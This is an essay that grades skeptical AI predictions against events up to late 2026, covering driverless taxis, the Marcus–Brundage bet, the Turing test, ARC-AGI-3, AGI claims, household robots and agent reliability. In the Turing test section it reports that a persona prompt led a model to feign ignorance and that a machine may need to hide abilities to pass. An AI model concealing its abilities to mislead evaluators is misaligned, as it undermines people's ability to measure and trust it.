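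These are harder to grade than the 2018 forecasts. Nobody can measure "pathetic", and a company could claim that its chatbot met the last condition by printing links to its sources. The humanoid forecast is the most useful because safety regulators will have to decide whether people may work beside the robots. In the 2026 scorecard, Brooks explains his doubt by noting that an ordinary industrial robot has a red button that cuts power to its motors, but a balancing robot that loses power may fall on someone.

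Brooks gave a date for human-level AI separately from these forecasts, to the technology writer Martin Ford, who interviewed 23 leading figures in the field for *Architects of Intelligence* (2018). Ford asked each for the year by which there would be a 50% chance of human-level AI. Eighteen answered, and their average was 2099. Only Kurzweil and Brooks let Ford print their names beside their dates. Kurzweil's answer, 2029, was the earliest, and Brooks's, 2200, was the latest. Since Brooks's answer allows for an earlier arrival, a human-level machine in 2150 would not contradict him, but one in 2030 would be strong evidence that he had badly misjudged the problem.

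### Waymo and the forecast for 2032

The most disputed forecast is that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with "arbitrary" pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a restricted area. By the end of 2024 Waymo was carrying the public around much of San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat. In January 2025 Brooks conceded that the service "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. But he put such cases under "hemming and hawing", and in July 2026 he gave Waymo as his first example of why he still wants to "claim accuracy" for them. He leaves this forecast out of his count of open ones, so he apparently considers it closed.

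Brooks's main objection is that people help the cars. Some talk to passengers, some send commands, such as to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers shut doors that passengers have left open. He raised this objection before Waymo succeeded. The 2020 scorecard reprints a comment from January 2019 in which he said that driverless means no human driver in the vehicle, "or even operating it remotely".

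His second reason is that the stops are not truly arbitrary, because Waymo's software determines where the car stops. One car let him out half a block from his house in the rain. In August 2026, another ride ended in the wrong place even though he had spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

Brooks also described a driverless car that seemed to need a person's judgment. In November 2025, a delivery truck was unloading outside his house on a steep, narrow street, with a nine-foot load sticking out. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked straight at it to make it back up, and it tried twice more before turning round. He inferred that the car had requested help and that somebody had told it which way to go.

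One argument for counting the forecast as a miss is that the remote staff advise the car but don't steer it, so it is doubtful that they are "operating it remotely". Also, no one outside Waymo knows how often they help. Brooks cited reports of once every one or two miles, while a reader in *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), a discussion of his post on the forum Hacker News, had heard from friends that it was less than once every 100 miles.

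Suppose a car averages 15 miles an hour and requests help every two miles, or every eight minutes. If each request takes half a minute of someone's time, one person could in principle look after 16 cars. At one request per 100 miles, one person could look after 800. As Brooks says, the difference matters a great deal to Waymo's costs, but the car does nearly all of the driving at either rate.

The word "arbitrary" doesn't make the forecast correct either. Brooks's list also has an easier version of a driverless taxi service, in which cars stop only at marked points, like buses. Compared with that version, "arbitrary" most naturally means that passengers can travel between ordinary addresses. Waymo's passengers can, though they sometimes have to walk the last few yards.

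Brooks also applied a different rule when he settled his other taxi forecast, the one about 50 cities. He said he would count "Waymo style services" with remote help as driverless, because the world had changed since 2018. That made the forecast easier to refute but didn't change the result, since Waymo was nowhere near 50 cities. Under the same rule, his 2032 forecast would have been wrong by about eight years, so "overtaken" is the fairer grade for it.

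### What the scorecard can show

Brooks chose the questions, wrote the definitions and decides whether each forecast was right. Another reader in the Hacker News discussion suggested that he put his forecasts on an independent forecasting site, where rules fixed in advance would have settled the argument about Waymo. Brooks says he has never changed the text of his forecasts, but his scorecard for 2020 gives 2022 as the date for the first driverless taxi service, while the later scorecards give 2021.

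A bigger weakness is that "no earlier than" forecasts are easy to get right. Someone who wrote "no earlier than 2028" beside a hundred inventions from science fiction would be right about almost all of them. A "by" forecast is riskier because the event has to happen. Of the seven forecasts that Brooks settled in July 2026, the six "no earlier than" forecasts were right, and the only "by" forecast, about regular tourist flights to the edge of space, was wrong.

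Brooks sometimes treats his "no earlier than" dates as rough estimates of when something will happen, as well as lower limits. He wrote in July that his dates for household robots were "in real danger" because nobody had demonstrated one. A delay cannot disprove a prediction that something will not happen before 2030, so he must have meant these dates as estimates too. On that reading, he has been too optimistic about robots, as he says himself.

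A lower limit on when something will happen is still informative if other people expect it sooner. Brooks collected 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that executives and others had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his reckoning none of those had come true. In April 2019 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, said that a million of its robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee jokingly agreed to eat all the Tesla robotaxis on the road at the end of that year, and there were none.

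The fixed dates also make his list much easier to check than his other warnings. Hiltzik (2024), in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, quotes Brooks as saying that another AI winter, a collapse of interest and funding, may be "just around the corner". No such winter had come by late 2026, but the warning cannot be marked wrong because he said "may" and gave no year.

### Marcus's offers to Elon Musk

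Gary Marcus, who had written with Ernest Davis about the slow progress on common sense, offered Elon Musk a bet in 2022. Musk had said that year that he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the power and flexibility of human intelligence, by 2029. In an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus listed five things he predicted AI would not be able to do in 2029: follow a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write long programs without bugs, and turn mathematicians' proofs into a form that a computer can check. He would lose if machines managed three of them.

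Marcus first offered Musk a $100,000 bet (The Next Web, 2022). In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) announced a larger stake from several backers. Musk did not accept.

In 2024 Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025. Marcus offered another bet in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, and Musk again did not take it, though he would probably have lost. *2025 in AI predictions*, a later review, judged a very similar forecast of Musk's "mostly false", but said the uneven abilities of current models made the question hard to settle.

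### The bet with Miles Brundage

At the end of that year, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet Marcus that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* The loser gives money to a charity of the winner's choice, $2,000 if Marcus loses and $20,000 if Brundage does. Each also pledged to give the money away whatever happened, so the bet decides who picks the charity.

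At ordinary stakes, ten-to-one odds make sense for Brundage only if he thinks he has at least a 10/11, or 91%, chance of winning. If the ten tasks were independent and AI were equally likely to accomplish each one, he would need about an 89% chance on each. They aren't independent, since a model that could write a great novel could probably write a good obituary too. But the calculation shows how confident he had to be about every task, including the hardest. Marcus and Brundage warn readers not to infer from the odds that Marcus lacked confidence.

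Judges accepted by both Marcus and Brundage will decide the bet. They must find that a machine could have done the tasks with about a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of a person's work per task, even if none has actually done them. Some tailoring is allowed, but not ten separate systems. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks such as cooking because progress in hardware is hard to predict and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

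The table combines the two lists. The last column is an estimate for late 2026, since the judges have not yet ruled.

| Task | Deadline | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain the plot and characters without inventing anything | 2027 and 2029 | Unproven for whole films |
| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | 2027 and 2029 | Probably done |
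| Cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen | 2029 | Not done |
| Write obituaries as good as those in the *New York Times*, with no invented facts | 2027 | Good prose, but invention is still a risk |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours, and solve original puzzles in it | 2027 | Unproven for "almost any" game |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | 2027 | Close, but reliability is in doubt |
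| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language | 2027 and 2029 | Length is no longer the obstacle, but bugs are |
| Write books that could win a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help | 2027 | No known example |
| Write screenplays that could win an Oscar, with little or no human help | 2027 | No known example |
| Make scientific discoveries that could win a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help | 2027 | Arguable |
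| Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | 2027 and 2029 | Probably within reach |

Several of these tasks depend on reliability more than on ability. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time on some easy-to-check software jobs that would take a person years. For a 90% success rate, the jobs would have to be short enough for a person to finish in hours or days. Marcus asked for reliably bug-free code, so a model that succeeds half the time falls short. Legal work also requires reliability, since one invented case can ruin a brief. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives scores of 60 to 90% on tests of professional work, including legal reasoning.

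The proof task has the clearest test. After a mathematician objected to the original wording, Marcus and Brundage narrowed it to 20 papers from different areas that rely mostly on results already in formal libraries. The machine must convert all 20 into formal proofs. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that machines can write formal mathematics on a huge scale, but this task requires converting a given proof. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows how conversion can fail, because the Lean version did not match the argument in the paper.

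The discovery task may cause the most argument. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is surely a big enough achievement, but Alpöge chose the problem and the approach, which is more than "little or no" human involvement. The literature task is less debatable. In *hurtling through 2026*, a forum post, two AI models agree that AI could not yet turn a one-paragraph prompt into a ten-hour text adventure as good as an admired human one. Their opinion is weak evidence, but no one has produced a prize-worthy book or screenplay that a machine wrote alone.

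Brundage loses if machines fail more than two tasks, so he would lose if the judges rejected only the book, the screenplay and the discovery. At one point 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. The same page listed a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's earlier predictions would fail before 2030, in which case he would have lost the bet that Musk ignored. The bet with Brundage has an earlier deadline and requires eight successes instead of three, including work at the level of the best writers and scientists.

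## How the meaning of intelligence shifts after machines succeed

If machines complete the tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet, some people may say that the tasks never needed intelligence. This would be the AI effect, the tendency to stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, observed that whenever someone got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, a "chorus of critics" replied, "That's not thinking" (reprinted in the blog Daring Fireball, 2016). In an essay for the website Edge, McCorduck argued that the dispute was about a social definition of "thinking", not a scientific one. She thought it had mattered most to intellectuals who based their identity on their intelligence.

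People usually quote the computer scientist Larry Tesler as saying that "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". In his *CV*, Tesler writes that he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", around 1970. The popular version is a fairly harmless description of a research field. Software that reads printed text was once AI research and is now an ordinary product, so researchers work on something else. Tesler's own version describes people who define humanity partly by its unique intelligence, and who therefore conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do is not intelligence.

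Tesler's version is the one that makes predictions hard to grade. Suppose a critic predicted in 1970 that no machine would ever do anything that requires intelligence. If "intelligence" means whatever machines haven't done yet, the prediction stays true whatever machines do. *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, points out that conventional usage determines what "intelligent" means, and that ordinary words such as "water" are vague too. Usage can change, but a fair grader has to use the meaning a forecast's words had when the critic wrote them.

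### Hofstadter on chess

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter speculated that there might be chess programs that could beat anyone, but that "they will be programs of general intelligence" and as temperamental as people. Asked for a game, such a program might answer that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Hofstadter was treating general intelligence as a precondition for beating everyone at chess. Deep Blue refuted this in 1997 when it beat the world champion, even though it could not hold a conversation.

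After Kasparov won an earlier match against Deep Blue in 1996, Davis already considered the speculation "thoroughly disproved" in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. He noted that Deep Blue could not say what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. But he also called Hofstadter "profoundly right", because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game to see where the machine was weak. Davis added that this point would hold even if a later program overcame this human ability, as one did the next year. He may be right about the value of abstract thought, but the match was not good evidence for his view, because he would not have counted a loss against it.

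By 1997 these three beliefs could not all be true:

1. Only a general intelligence can beat the best human player at chess.
2. Deep Blue can beat the best human player at chess.
3. Deep Blue is not a general intelligence.

Some people responded to Deep Blue's victory by denying that it was intelligent, and others by concluding that chess had never needed general intelligence. The first response implies the second, but it lets people avoid mentioning that they once thought chess did need it. Hofstadter did admit in 2001 that he had been wrong. In Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he grants that Deep Blue plays very good chess but asks "so what?", since we learn nothing from it about how people play. That is a reasonable complaint from someone who studies the human mind, but his 1979 speculation was about who would win.

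### Evasion or learning

The argument for calling such revisions evasion is that they nearly always count against machines. People find the flaw in a test soon after a machine passes it. If they were only correcting mistakes about tests, they would find about as often that a test had been unfair to a machine that failed it. Tesler's remark about animals also suggests a motive, which is to keep intelligence for people alone.

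These shifts in meaning can be defended as learning, because a test gives only indirect evidence of intelligence. A person who plays chess well learned it with the same brain she uses for everything else, whereas a program that plays well may be unable to do anything else. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a program has general intelligence. Suppose also that a program with general intelligence would beat the champion half the time, and one without it would win one time in a thousand. A win then raises the chance that the program has general intelligence to 0.005/(0.005 + 0.00099), or about 83%. But if programs without general intelligence also win half the time, a win leaves the chance at 1%. Deep Blue showed that a program without general intelligence could win, so people were right to stop treating victory at chess as evidence of general intelligence.

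Three questions help to tell learning from evasion:

- Did the critic state the criterion before a machine met it?
- Does the critic admit that the old prediction failed?
- Could a machine fail to satisfy the critic's new criterion, and could it also succeed?

Hofstadter does well on the first two. So do the designers of the Winograd schemas, who called the defeat of their test sobering and proposed a different kind of test. Brooks does less well, because he conceded that Waymo's service looked like what he had ruled out but then created a new category for it. The critic in The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* fails on the third, because no feat could change his mind and his view is therefore not a forecast. He starts from Lovelace's remark that a computer can do whatever people know how to order it to perform. He concludes that computers will keep performing feats that look like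 thinking while critics like him insist that they are "doing no such thing".

### The Turing test in 2025

Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the person from the machine after five minutes of questions. He was too optimistic about the date. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) report what they consider the first time a machine passed the standard version of Turing's test. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at once for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The analysis covers 1,023 games played by 126 psychology students at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 online workers.

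The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa 3.1, and Weizenbaum's 1960s program ELIZA. In some games GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also had instructions to adopt the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, usually answers in fewer than five words and never ends a sentence with a full stop. The table shows how often judges took the machine for the person.

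| Machine | All judges | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

If judges could not tell the machine from the person, they would choose the machine as the human about 50% of the time. ELIZA's low score shows that they were not just guessing. With the persona, GPT-4.5 scored well above 50% in both groups, so judges found it more convincing than the real people. Turing's standard is easier to meet, because it allows judges to be right up to 70% of the time. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa still met it with the online workers but narrowly missed it with the students.

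Some philosophers object that the Turing test is too easy because human judges are fallible. Jones and Bergen trace this objection back to 1964, so it predates the machines' success. Their experiment partly supports it. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. A witness's ignorance was one of the better signs that it was human, and the model's persona included an instruction not to pretend to know much about the world. A machine may therefore have to hide some of its abilities in order to pass.

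Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems and doesn't directly test intelligence. They suggest that Turing may have seen a lack of intelligence as the biggest obstacle to seeming human, and that people now look for social skill because computers have become so good at logic and arithmetic. They reject the complaint that the persona is just a trick, arguing that a machine can't win by tricks alone because it must seem more human than a real person in the same game. Their argument is unconvincing because judges cited style of language more than anything else, so a better style could have been enough to win.

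The prediction that no machine would pass a five-minute test with ordinary judges has now proved wrong. A critic can fairly ask for longer conversations with expert judges, since a machine could fail that test, as long as the critic also admits that machines have passed the original one.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI is a series of tests from the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded. The third version, launched in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so players must explore to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve every game. The score depends on how many actions a player needs, compared with the median for people who completed the same level. About 500 members of the public helped set this baseline.

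When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best models scored about 0.5%. Soon afterwards, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software around a model that controls, among other things, what it remembers between moves. ARC Prize's standard harness lets every model keep only the notes it writes. The other used OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning and compress long histories.

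OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued in July that the standard harness made GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, look much weaker than it was. The complaint is reasonable, because people don't forget their reasoning after every move. But measuring progress requires testing both models with the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. With that harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

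Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize said in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". Yet ARC Prize also said in September that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It had taken the same position when it launched the benchmark, saying that a near-perfect score would not prove that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize admits it was wrong to expect that machines would still need more actions than people even when they solved a game. In OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

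ARC Prize does less well on the third question. It is considering new tests of "open-ended innovation" and of AI systems that improve themselves, but has not said what score on them would count as AGI. If it made a harder test whenever models mastered the last one, the series could never show that AGI had arrived. But its definition of AGI implies an end point, because it requires a system to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The series would have to stop when nobody could find a skill that people learn more efficiently than machines.

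### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

After Astra's release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that it "has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition or a test. Many researchers disagreed with them in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) and in Musser's *Scientific American* article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November restarted the argument, and Elon Musk and Yann LeCun took opposite sides in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). Google's AI chief took an intermediate view in Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

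| Who | Has AGI arrived? | Reason or test |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Yes, perhaps with Astra | Its ARC-AGI-3 score and its skill at operating a computer |
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Google | Yes, with the first LLMs | They could do things nobody had directly trained them to do |
| Elon Musk | Yes, and superintelligence too | The proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Not until 2028 or 2029 | Models still need to learn continuously, remember better and reason consistently |
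| Toby Walsh, University of New South Wales | No | He expects to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't |
| Joscha Bach, California Institute for Machine Consciousness | No | A truly intelligent system would learn from far less text |
| Ben Goertzel, SingularityNET Foundation | No | Astra lacks a creative spark |
| Yann LeCun | No | No car can drive itself everywhere, and no robot matches an eight-year-old |
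| Rebecca Johnson, University of Sydney | The evidence can't show it | There is no stable definition to test |

LeCun's tests are clear, and a machine could pass them. He pointed out that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and a reader replied that they have also had 17 years of training. His examples count against Musk's claim of superintelligence, but less against claims of AGI, because a person who can't drive can still be intelligent. A skeptic can easily win Walsh's test, because machines' abilities are so uneven that someone can usually find a simple thing they get wrong. Nobody can grade Goertzel's "creative spark" without a test for it.

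In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but says that AGI would not have needed a human mathematician to guide it. That standard is too high for human-level AI, because nearly every human mathematician would fail it. In his September answer to Huang, Marcus referred to the ten tasks from his bet with Brundage. These are a better criterion, because he had published them almost two years earlier and a machine could complete them.

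The Riemann hypothesis may now lose its status as a test of intelligence, as chess did. According to Understanding AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about AI, said people had named it in advance as the "obvious coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. The article also considers the opposite possibility, that the ability to prove such theorems does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Skeptics who take that view face the same three questions as Hofstadter did. Their case is also harder to make than it was in 1997, because Deep Blue only played chess, while Claude writes poems and computer programs as well as proofs.

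### When enthusiasts lower the standard

Definitions can also shift in the machines' favour. Musser writes that the field used to redefine the boundary between machines and people after every advance to keep them apart, and that AI companies are now trying to remove it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Brockman did not show that Astra does this. His main evidence was a set of puzzle games, and their makers had already said that mastering them would not prove it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", which would leave no claim to check. In Etzioni's survey, superintelligence meant surpassing the best people in practically every field. Musk's claim is weaker still under that definition, because the Riemann hypothesis belongs to one field.

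Agüera y Arcas more carefully separates generality from level of ability, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general but barely articulate. By that definition, AGI arrived some years ago. But a machine can also be an AGI without doing any task as well as a person, so the arrival of AGI would not refute a skeptic who predicted that machines would never reach the human level.

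## Skeptical predictions that still stand in late 2026

Many of the skeptical predictions that still stand concern physical work. LeCun denied that AGI had arrived partly because no robot matches an eight-year-old. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Rodney Brooks, had made that comparison more exact in 2025 by proposing fifteen challenges for humanoid robots, all of which an eight-year-old can do. They include hanging up a dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand.

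### Hands and touch

In September 2025, Brooks predicted that humanoid robots able to step into people's manual jobs would not arrive for decades, and that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* cites Holson's challenges in support of both predictions.

Figure and Tesla plan to train their robots on video of people using their hands. Brooks objects that video leaves out touch. In an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long, although she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. Leon reports in *Humanoid Robots Could Be Doing Your Laundry and Dishes Within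 Two Years* that IRON, a new humanoid from the Chinese carmaker XPENG, has a little over 1,500 touch sensors on its whole body.

Nobody has a large collection of touch data to train robots on either. Brooks points out that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text after engineers had spent decades finding ways to record and transmit them to other people. Telephone companies, for example, had worked out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs. No one has a comparable way to record, transmit and play back touch. Holson adds that people who create training examples by steering a robot remotely can't feel what it touches and can do little more with its fingers than open and close them. He guesses the resulting movements are accurate to between one and three centimetres.

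One reader objected that LLMs mastered language without experience of the things words refer to, so enough video might produce dexterity in the same way. The objection is good because LeCun made much the same mistake about tables and text. But the reader also noted that dexterity data doesn't exist on the scale of the internet. Another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires, and that nobody without touch can reach into a bag and pick out the right object unseen.

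The company Physical Intelligence has tried several of Holson's challenges. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research institute Epoch AI, puts its average success rate at about 52%. Its robot turned a key in a lock at about a fifth of human speed, and seemed to have been trained on those particular locks. Some failures had nothing to do with learning. For example, the robot's gripper was too wide to go inside a shirt sleeve, according to eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test*.

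The prediction about robot hands still stands. To refute it, a company would have to sell a robot hand that could find the keys in a stranger's bag and then button a child's coat, at roughly human speed and without practising on that bag or coat.

### Walking machines and personal care

Brooks also argues that a full-size walking robot is dangerous to stand beside, and he advises people to stay three metres away. Today's humanoids balance by making fast corrections with powerful motors. If one falls anyway, its metal legs may be swinging freely with the energy from those motors. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass (2³) and needs eight times the energy for similar movements. It also falls twice as far, so it hits the floor with sixteen times the energy.

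A reader who appeared to speak for Agility Robotics, which makes the walking robot Digit, replied that 24 months was a conservative estimate for a version that could safely leave its enclosure in a factory. Brooks told him not to hold his breath. The 24 months end around autumn 2027, when it will be possible to check who was right about factories.

Manufacturers can avoid the danger by making robots lighter or putting them on wheels. But Brooks points out that lighter robots are too weak to support an elderly person, which human carers do constantly. His 2018 forecast that robots would not give such care before 2028 looks likely to hold, and there is very little evidence against it. The broader doubt about personal care would be refuted if a robot got frail people out of bed and onto the toilet every day, in their own homes and with no more injuries than human carers cause.

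### Household robots in 2026

A demonstration shows what a robot did once, in a place its makers chose. Brooks complains that the "homes" in humanoid videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people. Some demonstrations also depend on a hidden operator. In November 2026, Elon Musk said that Tesla's Optimus would wash, dry and put away dishes within 12 to 18 months. At a conference that month, the robot handed out snacks, but a person was controlling it remotely, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts Tesla's Optimus Robot Will Wash, Dry and Put Away*.

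In February 2026, Rivière and Denain went beyond demonstrations and assessed six household jobs by how often robots succeeded at them and whether the robots could handle new homes and objects.

| Job | Stage in February 2026 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in the lab | Commercial use with the full range of ordinary clothes |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in the lab | Success at the first try |
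| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in the lab | One robot that could load the dishwasher, put things away and wipe the surfaces |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits in the lab | Lifting the bag out of an indoor bin and closing it |
| Water plants | Significant limits in the lab | Keeping water off the leaves and floor |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | Pasta, salad and learning a new recipe |

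Since then, the best measured results have come from Sunday, a Californian company whose two-armed robot, Memo, moves on wheels. In July 2026, Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reported that Memo had folded 778 of 785 garments (99.1%) in homes that were new to it. Memo took a median of 2 minutes 13 seconds per garment. Sunday fixed the scoring rules in advance and published video of every attempt, but its own team did the grading. The company had spent several months testing in employees' homes and Airbnbs, according to News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026).

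Another of Sunday's experiments shows why testing in unfamiliar homes matters. A version of the model trained without the company's large general training set succeeded 96% of the time in familiar surroundings but only 14% of the time with new rooms and clothes. A video of this version in its usual room would have looked nearly perfect. With the full training set, the model succeeded 100% of the time in both settings. Each figure comes from only 50 attempts.

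Sunday sent its robot, Memo, to 20 households from its waiting list that autumn. 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, reports that Memo handled 1,860 garments in 121 sessions over several weeks. It had no hardware failures and worked without remote control 99.8% of the time. At the speed measured in July, that much folding would take about 72 hours, so people would have steered the robot for less than nine minutes. These are the company's own figures, and the 99.8% doesn't measure how many garments were folded well.

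This is real progress, and it contradicts at least one doubter if a robot on wheels counts as a humanoid. In Fast Company's *China is deploying the first home cleaning humanoid robot butlers*, Mark Rolston, who designed a humanoid for the company Apptronik, said that a humanoid might enter some homes in 2026 but "won't get anything done". Memo, which moves on wheels, folded a lot of laundry.

Folding clothes does not refute Brooks, however. Holson had already explained that towels and T-shirts suit today's robots because a pinching grip is enough, the robot can see how it is holding the cloth, and an error of a centimetre or two does no harm. Sunday's success is also no evidence against Brooks, because Sunday avoided two of the practices he criticised. Its robot, Memo, uses wheels, and Sunday collects training data from people wearing gloves with sensors laid out like those on Memo's hands.

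In July, Memo's other chores, such as vacuuming and making coffee, did not yet meet Sunday's own reliability standard. Longer jobs are difficult even in simulation. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* cites a Stanford report in which the best method scored 89.4% on a test of short, simple tasks, while the best team completed only 12.4% of realistic household activities.

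People can already order home robots. PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026) lists Weave's Isaac 1 at $7,999 and 1X's Neo at $20,000. But Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels* says Neo does chores while a person in a headset controls it. The skeptical claim will no longer hold when ordinary buyers have a robot that does most daily chores in most homes, including cluttered ones with stairs, without an operator or retraining for each house.

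### Succeeding nearly every time

Errors also add up, even at Memo's success rate of 99.1% per garment. If its failures are independent, it will fold a load of 15 garments without a failure only 87% of the time (0.991¹⁵), so about one load in eight will need attention. That is tolerable for laundry, but the start-up Generalist told The Robot Report that some robot tasks need a success rate above 99% to be useful at all.

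In 2023, LeCun used this kind of arithmetic to make a prediction about LLMs. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. He thought only a major redesign could fix this.

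The prediction has failed in that form. Models now solve hard problems with far more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning, because they can detect a mistake and go back. In formal mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean also rejects any false step. A weaker claim still stands for work that is checked less strictly. Gary Marcus made one version of it at the start of 2025, when he predicted that AI agents would be far from reliable that year, except perhaps in very narrow uses.

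The best-known evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's 50% time horizon, and METR calculates an 80% horizon in the same way.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as reported in March 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes |
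| Claude Opus 4.5, as reported in December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew nearly fivefold in nine months, but the 80% horizon less than doubled. METR warned that its estimates were rough, with a plausible range for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of under two hours to over twenty. By May 2026 an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, and METR said its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and usually automatic scoring.

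Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested in 2025 that agents might fail at a constant rate for each minute of a task. The chance of success would then halve each time the task's length increased by the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would therefore succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less. Ord's model is simple, and the gap for Opus 4.5 was wider than it predicts, but it shows why an agent with a long 50% horizon can still need supervision.

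Parts of the claim about reliability are proving false as agents become able to complete longer tasks. An agent would refute the whole claim by completing 99 of 100 varied, week-long jobs it had never seen, with nobody checking its work until the end and no automatic test to guide it.

### Learning from experience

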